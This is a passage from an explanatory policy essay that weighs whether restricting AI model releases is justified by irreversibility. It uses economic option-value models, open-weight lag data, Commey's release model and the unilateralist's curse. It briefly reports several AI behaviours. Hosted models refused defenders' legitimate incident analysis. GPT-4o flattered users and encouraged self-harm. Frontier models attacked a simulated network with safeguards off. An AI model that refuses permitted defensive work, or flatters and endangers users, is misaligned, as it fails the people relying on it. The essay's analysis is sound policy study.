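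Acting now has two benefits. It avoids the harm from ten years of emissions, worth $0.824 billion. It also avoids the harm from later emissions if each ton turns out to do only $10 of damage a year, because a society that had waited would then never adopt the policy. This outcome has a one-in-two chance, which makes the second benefit worth $0.419 billion. The total is $1.243 billion, slightly less than the opportunity cost, so it is better to wait.

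| Case | Opportunity cost of acting now ($ billion) | Benefit of acting now ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year instead of 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Harm becomes $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Slower decay makes the damage closer to irreversible. Each ton does harm for longer, so preventing it is worth more, while the policy costs the same. The benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion, and society should no longer wait. Supporters of the irreversibility argument usually have this effect in mind.

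### How more uncertainty can count against restriction

When the possible harms are $0 and $40 a ton, the average is still $20 but the outcome is more uncertain. The benefit of acting now falls from $1.243 billion to $0.824 billion, even though the risk of a $40 harm might seem to strengthen the case for immediate protection.

If the harm turns out to be high, a society that waited will adopt the policy after ten years and from then on have the same protection as one that acted early. Making the high outcome worse therefore doesn't change the comparison between them. If the harm turns out to be zero, the society that acted early has spent $2 billion on a policy that does nothing useful after the tenth year. The wider spread of outcomes increases that regret without changing the average harm.

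Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because only the outcome that is good news for society affects the value of waiting. It is a variant of the "bad news principle" that the economist Ben Bernanke described in 1983 for business investment. The effect can outweigh slower decay. With harms of $0 and $40 and decay of only 1% a year, waiting is still better by $0.341 billion.

In the AI example, more uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose a safe tool brings a gain of 20 in period two and a dangerous one causes a loss of 100. The average for period two is still −4, and release is still worth 6, but restriction with learning is now worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 instead of 8. The wider spread strengthens the case for restriction because the developer can't undo a release but can lift a restriction without penalty.

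More uncertainty therefore favours delaying whichever step is hard to undo. If only release is irreversible, uncertainty supports restriction. If restriction also has large sunk costs, uncertainty may also be a reason to delay restricting. People have used this reasoning against early AI laws, as a later section explains.

Pindyck also studied a version in which society can adopt the policy at any time and the harm keeps changing unpredictably. Under his main assumptions about that uncertainty, society should adopt the policy only when its expected benefits are more than twice its cost, rather than as soon as they exceed the cost, as in a standard analysis.

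### Policies that society can partly undo

The irreversibility argument assumes that whoever imposes a limit can lift it later. In Pindyck's model, whether this matters depends on how much a reversal recovers. Suppose that society can abandon the policy after ten years if the harm turns out to be low, and recover 90% of the $2 billion. The opportunity cost of acting now drops to $0.726 billion. The benefit also drops, to $0.824 billion, because society would start polluting again if the harm were low. Acting now becomes the better choice because its benefit exceeds its opportunity cost.

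A small refund doesn't have this effect. In the base case, the right to reverse the policy is worthless if society can recover less than 62.5% of the cost. Society would keep the policy even after learning that the harm is low, because resuming emissions would do more damage than the refund is worth. If the possible harms are $0 and $40, society would reverse the policy for even a small refund when the harm turned out to be zero, but it should act early only if it can recover more than about 75% of the cost.

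A clause allowing a regulator to lift a limit on AI is therefore weak evidence that the limit is reversible. Companies stop paying for licences and inspections when a rule ends, so that part of the cost is recoverable, but a research programme that ended because its staff couldn't get a model may not restart. Pindyck adds that environmental policy often involves large political sunk costs, because governments find it difficult to adopt a new policy or change an existing one. A later section discusses whether limits on technology have been easy to lift.

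Pindyck also considered policies of different sizes. In one case, eliminating all emissions costs $3 billion, and each further ton costs more to eliminate than the one before. If the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, society should wait ten years, then eliminate about 212,500 tons a year if the harm is high but only about 4,200 if it is low. If the first ton costs only $1,000, society should act now and eliminate about 183,000 tons a year.

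Modest precautions can therefore be worth taking early even when a strict policy should wait. For example, a developer might spend a few weeks testing a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Such testing is a much smaller burden than a general ban on publishing capable models, and it leaves much less to undo if the danger turns out to be small.

### Which irreversibility is larger

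Environmental economists use several names for the two opposing effects but broadly agree on their direction. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes lasting damage as a reason to adopt a policy earlier and the policy's sunk cost as a reason to adopt it later. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes a related finding by Charles Kolstad. When pollution is permanent and controlling it has no sunk cost, faster learning makes it best to pollute less in the first period. When the controls do have sunk costs, uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of first-period pollution.

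Which effect is larger in a given case is therefore an empirical question. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that the economic effect is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage. This counts against treating irreversibility as an automatic argument for restriction. In an earlier abstract for the same paper, Sims listed both sunk costs and political inflexibility as sources of economic irreversibility.

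But the result comes from environmental problems, and Sims and Finnoff reexamined it for cases where the damage has a tipping point. They suggest that people may keep disagreeing about environmental policy because they define precaution differently and hold different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is.

One example is the spread of Asian carp through American rivers. People introduced the fish into the Mississippi, and they have moved north, harming commercial fisheries and other species. A waterway connects the river to the Great Lakes, and the usual view is that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established there. The measures that might keep them out also have large sunk costs.

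Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe this as a question of which of two thresholds society reaches first. The environmental threshold is the point at which the damage becomes irreversible, and the economic threshold is the point at which the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk costs of a response. Society can still prevent the damage if it reaches the economic threshold first. Otherwise the damage is inevitable, because a response becomes worth its cost only after it is too late.

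A government that waits for clear evidence of serious misuse before it limits an open-weight model may get that evidence only after thousands of people have copied the weights. Waiting would have avoided needless limits on models that proved harmless, but it would have made the limit on the dangerous one useless.

### From pollution to AI models

Most quantities in Pindyck's model have a rough counterpart in decisions about AI.

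| In Pindyck's model | In AI release |
|---|---|
| Yearly emissions | New releases of capable open-weight models |
| Pollution already in the environment | Dangerous capability already in circulation |
| Rate of decay | How quickly defences make existing copies less dangerous |
| Harm from each ton | Harm that people do with the released models |
| Ten-year wait | Time until tests or experience reveal the danger |
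| Sunk cost of the policy | Lost research, closed firms and spending on enforcement that nobody can recover |
| Recoverable share of the cost | Costs that end, or losses that people can make good, when the limit ends |

The rate of decay is the most useful of these comparisons. If defenders can quickly repair the software that attackers would target, the case for early restriction is weaker. The danger from fake sexual images hardly decays, because no repair prevents them. Governments can also try to change the rate. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* analyses a policy that speeds up nature's absorption of pollution, and paying for faster software repairs would be a similar policy for AI.

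The comparison between pollution and publishing a model's weights is weaker when it comes to how damage builds up. If a factory pollutes for ten years before a government regulates it, the regulation still prevents the pollution that would have followed. Publishing the weights makes the whole capability available at once, so a later limit can only prevent future releases.

Pindyck's model therefore fits a government's choice of a long-term rule for many future releases better than a developer's decision about releasing one AI model. The two-period AI example is closer to that single decision. It can make sense for a developer to hold back a model until testers have examined it, and for a legislature to wait before passing a law that would be hard to repeal.

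The probabilities are also much less certain than the calculations make them seem. In the AI example, restricting the tool while learning more is better than releasing it once the chance of danger exceeds one in six, or about 17%. Above two in seven, or about 29%, release has a negative expected value, so even someone who ignores future learning should restrict the tool. Option value changes the decision only between those two figures. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 15% should therefore release the tool, while someone who puts it at 20% should wait, and there is no long record of comparable AI releases to settle a five-point disagreement.

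This problem gets worse when the possible harm is very severe. If the harm to society from a dangerous tool were 600 instead of 60, a 2% chance of danger would justify the same wait as a 20% chance does in the example. People would then have to distinguish a 2% chance from a 1% chance, which is even harder. Sunstein favours special precautions against catastrophic outcomes, but he warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves.

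Both models also assume that the uncertainty will be resolved at a set time. Pindyck himself doubted this in 1998. He saw little evidence that uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain and species extinction was disappearing, as opposed to people continually revising their estimates. AI may be similar, because users keep finding new ways to adapt a model after its first tests, and developers keep producing new models. Some dangers may also become visible only when many people use a tool, so restricting it could delay the information that was supposed to justify waiting.

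Finally, both calculations assume a single decision-maker. In the AI example, even if the developer waited, society could still suffer the loss in period two if a competitor published an equally dangerous tool in the meantime.

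## Whether withholding one tool keeps the capability scarce

A developer that withholds a model controls only that model. The irreversibility argument's third premise is that withholding a tool keeps its capability scarce, but whether it does also depends on what other developers publish and what attackers can steal or copy.

### The example with a substitute

In the AI example, restricting the tool and learning the truth was worth 8, and releasing it was worth 6. Let *q* be the chance that, if the tool is dangerous, somebody else publishes an equally dangerous one at the start of period two. If that happens, society loses 60 even though the developer held back. The tool has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from substitutes is 0.2 × 60 × *q*, or 12*q*, and restricting is worth 8 − 12*q*.

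Releasing is still worth 6, assuming a second dangerous tool adds no harm beyond the first. If a substitute is certain, restricting is worth −4, because people give up 10 in period one and suffer the same expected harm. Releasing is therefore better once *q* exceeds one in six.

In the notation of the last section, restriction is better when (1 − *q*)*pL* exceeds *b*. The threshold for *q* depends heavily on the other numbers. If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, or if people lost only 1 by waiting instead of 10, restriction would remain better until *q* reached eleven in twelve. A short delay in which people lose little can therefore be worthwhile even when a substitute is likely, provided that testers learn enough in that time.

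A substitute that is certain to arrive, but late, has much the same effect as one that might not arrive at all. Suppose harm builds up evenly through period two and the substitute arrives halfway through. Restriction then prevents half of the expected loss of 12 and is worth 2. It would beat release only if it delayed the substitute for more than five sixths of the period.

One assumption here makes restriction look worse than it is. If a substitute appears early, legitimate users can use it too, so they lose less by waiting for the original.

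### Routes to a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) lists the ways a determined actor might get around a restriction. Broadly, the actor could build the capability, steal it, imitate a hosted model, or wait for a rival to publish.

Independent development can be quick among companies that already have the chips and staff. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network described earlier, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By that summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it too, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview could not prevent that.

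If a thief copies a model's weights or a careless employee leaks them, whoever obtains them gets the capability the developer withheld without paying to train the model. A restriction therefore lasts only as long as the developer's security holds, which is why Commey counts laboratory security among the tools of policy.

Imitation works through distillation, which means training one model on a hosted model's answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, and says the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tests lend the accusation some support. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. If Kratsios is right, keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent distillation while the public can still query the model. Some actors may not need a copy, because they can buy access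 to the hosted model through an intermediary.

A withheld capability can still spread, most visibly when a rival releases a model that has it. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Closing a slow route to a capability achieves little while a fast one stays open. Commey gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates together. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker's rates are 0.2 for development, 0.1 for theft, 0.3 for imitation and 0.6 for a rival's release. The total is 1.2 a year, so the attacker would wait 10 months on average. Preventing all theft would lengthen the wait to about 11 months, while preventing rival releases would lengthen it to 20.

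### How quickly open models catch up

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack step by step. The short tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to those suited to an expert.

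On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was wider on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when Anthropic released it. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed by four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

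The open models were also cheaper to run. Full attack attempts cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI used advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Commey adds that these prices leave out hardware, staff and the work of reaching a target, and that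 AISI hasn't published a model-by-model breakdown of the 2025 figure. None of the results apply to biology or any other field outside hacking.

Other analysts have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI tracks it on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) included that result in their October round-up of Epoch AI's work in *The Epoch Brief*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

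| Analyst | What the analyst compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited in *Beyond the Binary* | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, with GLM-5.3 the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
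| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The methods differ too much to establish a precise trend, but the recent estimates all fall between three and seven months. The lag in cyber capabilities seems to have stopped shrinking after July. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

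Even with a stable lag, open models are becoming more dangerous, because the frontier they follow is moving. But the newest capability stays scarce for a while. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. In a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. By December the frontier had moved again. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

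The lag is evidence that withholding works for a time. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, open models would have caught up that day. They took about five months because the companies with the most capable models kept them closed. Premise 3 is therefore roughly true for the developer of a leading model, over a period of months.

The irreversibility argument is much weaker for a developer whose rivals have already published something similar. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't advance the hacking ability that was freely available. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks,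 the released version 81%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash 85.7%. An attacker could therefore recover about half of the skill Moonshot removed by downloading DeepSeek's model.

### Whom a restriction delays

A lag between release dates doesn't show how long a particular attacker or defender has to wait. A state agency might steal a model the week after its developer finishes training it, while a small hospital might need a year to start using one that is free to download. Commey built a mathematical model around this difference.

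Commey imagines a laboratory that has already built a dual-use AI model, and works out which way of handling it would be best for society. Three groups matter. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes while the laboratory restricts its model. Opportunistic adversaries have little money or skill, and their number grows as access gets cheaper. Defenders are the many separate firms, software maintainers and other organisations that protect systems.

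The laboratory can choose one of four policies:

- Controlled access, in which people use the model on the developer's servers or with its approval.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model now and the public gets it later.
- Safeguarded open weights, published immediately with default protections that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights, published immediately with almost no protections.

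Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group has a constant yearly rate, λ, so its chance of finding one next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. Its chance of finding one within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

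Society's welfare is the AI model's benefits minus its harms over time, with later years counting for less, minus a one-time loss from irreversible consequences. Harm grows with the adversaries' lead in capability over the defenders, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. In the baseline, open weights incur the one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies, while controlled access incurs none.

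Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability while the laboratory restricts its model. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes and ρ is the yearly discount rate, the group's expected access, in discounted years, is λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]. This rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and the defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, which would remove the adversaries' advantage but also increase their access.

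Proposition 2 measures how much capability release adds for a group by a chosen date. The expected gain is the model's usefulness to the group multiplied by e<sup>−λt</sup>, the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. Release therefore adds little for a group that would probably have found one. With the baseline rates, a date one year away, and a usefulness of 1 for everyone, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. It adds the full 1 for an opportunistic attacker who would never have found a substitute.

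Release doesn't always help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, defenders gain 0.22 from release and adversaries gain 0.82. In another case Commey gives, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so they still gain slightly more from release than defenders do (0.68 to 0.61).

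### When release overtakes control

Proposition 3 uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Releasing the weights gives sophisticated adversaries the capability at once, whatever the value of λ, the rate at which they find a substitute. Controlled access delays them, but the delay shrinks as λ rises, so a higher λ always strengthens the case for release. If controlled access is better when adversaries can never find a substitute, and release is better when they find one instantly, the better option must switch at exactly one value of λ in between.

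To find that rate, Commey first takes the amount by which control beats release when adversaries have no substitutes at all. Dividing this by the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries could do with the capability from the first day gives a ratio, θ. The threshold is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

For example, if θ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 1.05 a year. Release is then better if sophisticated adversaries need less than about 11 months on average to find a substitute.

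The threshold doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, controlled access is better even when sophisticated adversaries already have the capability. If the other benefits of openness are large enough, release is better even when those adversaries would never get it elsewhere. Commey also shows that the threshold usually falls as independent defenders become more productive, because broad access then brings more protection.

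If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not reduce the state's power and may leave defenders with fewer tools. Withholding can still be right, but only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits people give up.

### How often each policy wins

Commey then compared all four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which harm grows disproportionately as the gap between attackers and defenders widens. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this length as advice, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

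Commey tested how much the answer depended on the baseline by running 2,048 cases spread evenly across plausible ranges for 13 inputs, then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 cases in which it was best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
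| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each share depends on which cases Commey chose to include, so a policy that wins 43.6% of them does not have a 43.6% probability of being best. Controlled access, for example, wins only 7.7% of the cases with narrow ranges but almost ties for first place with wide ones. Many of the wins are also slight. In 118 of the 642 cases where the defender-first window was best, it led by less than 0.01.

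Controlled access wins 25.3% of the cases in the quarter of the map where sophisticated adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. Opportunistic misuse makes a larger difference, with controlled access winning 2.5% of cases where such misuse is lowest and 38.2% where it is highest. Its share also drops from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness rise. The speed of substitution is therefore one of several things a developer would need to know, and not the most important.

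Commey describes the inputs as illustrative and doesn't estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to get a usable substitute, or how many people attack others only because a public release made it easy. The AISI figures don't provide these measurements either. If every group could use an open model as soon as its developer published it, a typical lag of five or six months would mean a rate of about 2.2 a year for everyone. Commey's widest range for defenders stops at 1.5, which makes sense only if most defenders need several more months to put a published model to work.

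The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. This fits theft or secret development better than it fits open release, which has been the most important publicly visible route. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. Any advantage for attackers then had to come from better hardware, greater skill or fewer rules about what they could run.

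Safeguards on hosted models can put defenders at a disadvantage. Commey recounts how Hugging Face, investigating the attack on its systems in July 2026, tried to use commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands. The models refused because the material looked like hacking. The investigators completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The refusals hindered the defenders, but this is a single case, and they found a substitute.

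### Attackers with no other route

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, because they have no laboratory or stolen weights. Withholding a tool also delays them more reliably than it delays other attackers. A restriction may have little effect on an intelligence agency with its own AI programme, but it can shut out a teenager with a grudge or a small-time extortionist until somebody publishes a comparable model.

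Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 successfully attacked six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 worth of computing. In this Epoch AI experiment, mentioned earlier, the model worked out the flaws from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Many people who could never have found the flaws themselves could afford an attack at that price.

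Commey's result in favour of safeguarded open weights depends on deterring opportunistic misuse. The baseline assumes that default safeguards prevent 62% of it, even though experts can remove them. Recent open models may not meet that standard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers simply asked again. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Releases like these look more like Commey's minimally restricted weights, which were best in only 6.8% of cases.

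Once a capable model with weak safeguards is in circulation, opportunists can use it, so withholding a second model of the same quality doesn't deny them the capability. Restriction protects people from opportunists only in the months before the first such release.

### Many developers and one mistake

If rivals are likely to publish a substitute, a developer may conclude that its own restraint is pointless, but that likelihood can also support a rule that binds all developers. The philosophical basis for this reply is the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

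One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly thought that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not, and it took only one person with an optimistic view. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the general case, several agents can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want to take it only if it would do good, but each judges its value with some random error. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* agents has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is

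1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance of at least one release is 41%. With ten developers, it rises to 65%. A release can be this likely even if no developer is selfish or reckless and the average developer judges the danger correctly, because the most optimistic developer determines whether the model is released.

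The same arithmetic gives *q* in the AI example. If the developer has one rival with a 0.1 chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous substitute, *q* is 0.1 and restricting is worth 6.8, more than the 6 from releasing, so the developer should wait. With two such rivals, *q* is 0.19 and restricting is worth 5.7, so release is better. With four rivals, restricting is worth only 3.9. All five developers might reason this way and release, which would leave society with 6, whereas a rule that made them all wait for the test results would give it 8.

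An imperfect rule could also help. If it cut each rival's chance of a wrongful release from 0.1 to 0.02, four rivals would make *q* about 0.08, and restricting would be worth 7.1. The most that any rule could add here is 2, the difference between 8 and 6, so it would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. (A later section takes up those costs.)

The 41% figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same safety test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of at least one release could be as low as 10%. Commercial motives can make release more or less likely. As Commey points out, a company that sells hosted access may restrict access more than is good for society, while one that wants its model to become a standard may publish too readily, since other people suffer the harm from misuse.

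Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The agents can share what they know before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can consider that it may be the most optimistic member of the group and act only when the case looks unusually strong. They can also follow the group's decision, made by majority vote or through an existing institution, even if they disagree with it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

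A collective rule can create the opposite problem if it gives many bodies a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat wrongful blocking as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a safe model needed approval from five regulators, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one would block it would also be 41%. A single joint decision avoids both errors better than letting any one developer release a model or any one regulator block it.

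History gives some reason to doubt that people should defer to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises this concession. In their own paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse partly offset the suppression. They also note that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the step. The case for a joint decision is therefore stronger for published weights than for most of the inventions and ideas that dissenters have introduced.

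National law can't solve the problem alone. If each country sets its own rule, the unilateralist's curse reappears among governments, because the country with the most favourable view of release is the most likely to allow it. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, as Commey observes, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services don't give its government any power to recall copies abroad. A limit that binds only American developers would keep a capability scarce roughly until developers elsewhere catch up and choose to publish.

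## What is learned and protected while access is limited

The irreversibility argument's fourth premise is that the time gained by limiting access brings knowledge of the danger or protection against it. A few months' delay is worthwhile only if it does. Knowledge helps the developer decide whether to release the tool. Protection, such as repairs to vulnerable software, reduces the harm the tool can do, whoever ends up with it.

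### How much the time must achieve

In the AI example, restricting the tool was worth 8 because testers were certain to learn by the start of period two whether it was safe. Suppose instead that they learn this with probability *k*, and that if they fail, the developer keeps the tool restricted and gets 0. Restricting the tool in period one is then worth 8*k*. Releasing it is worth 6, so restricting is better only if *k* exceeds 75%. If the developer thinks the tests are as likely to fail as to succeed, restricting is worth 4, and the developer should release the tool.

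Now suppose the testers learn nothing, but defenders spend period one on repairs that reduce the possible loss from 60 to *m*. The developer then releases the tool in period two without knowing whether it is dangerous, and the expected total is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*m*. This is more than 6 only if *m* is below 10, so the repairs must prevent more than five sixths of the harm.

Defenses built while access is limited still help after a rival publishes a substitute. With a substitute certain to arrive, restriction was worth −4, because knowing about the danger did nothing to stop it. If defenders have cut the possible loss to 6 by the time the substitute arrives, restriction is worth 6.8 and is again better than release.

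In these figures, all the repairs count as a benefit of restriction. If defenders would make the same repairs just as quickly after a public release, immediate release would be better by 10, the benefit people get in period one. A head start for defenders matters only if, without it, attackers would strike before the repairs were finished or nobody would make the repairs.

### Facts that appear only in use

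Some facts about a tool emerge only when many people use it, so a strict limit on access can delay the information that was meant to justify the limit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. After the release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people were downloading the model's weights more than three million times a month.

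The usual answer to this problem is staged access, in which a developer admits users gradually and can stop at any point. Casper and colleagues recommend trying partial access before publishing weights, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans.

Staged access also gives people some of the benefits in the meantime. Suppose a hosted trial in period one brings 4 of the 10 units of benefit and does no harm. The trial is then worth 4 + 8*k*, which is more than immediate release whenever *k* exceeds 25%, so even a developer with only a modest chance of learning the truth should prefer the trial.

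A small trial misses rare problems, however. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 200 users has about a 2% chance of revealing it, while a service with a million users would produce about 100 cases. The people in the trial may also be unrepresentative. A group of vetted security teams can report how well a model finds flaws, but not what a bored teenager or an extortionist would try. Hosted access cannot show what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Developers can learn some of this by modifying the model themselves, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

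Some effects also depend on the number of users. One security team with a powerful scanner sends a software project a few useful reports, but hundreds of teams may send more than the project's volunteers can read.

Publishing the weights isn't necessarily a good way to discover these things either, since the developer can't see how people use the copies. The developer would learn more from a widely available hosted service.

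### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for using delay to prepare. She is responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks trying to deny access indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

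Toner argues that the cost of the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from getting help with an attack on a power grid, it has to control a fixed level of ability that more people can afford each year. She says a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

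She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner also criticises opponents of restriction who stop at this point, because showing that denying access won't work does not reduce the danger. She proposes using the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

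For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after major attacks. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't need AI, and she offers them all as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations.

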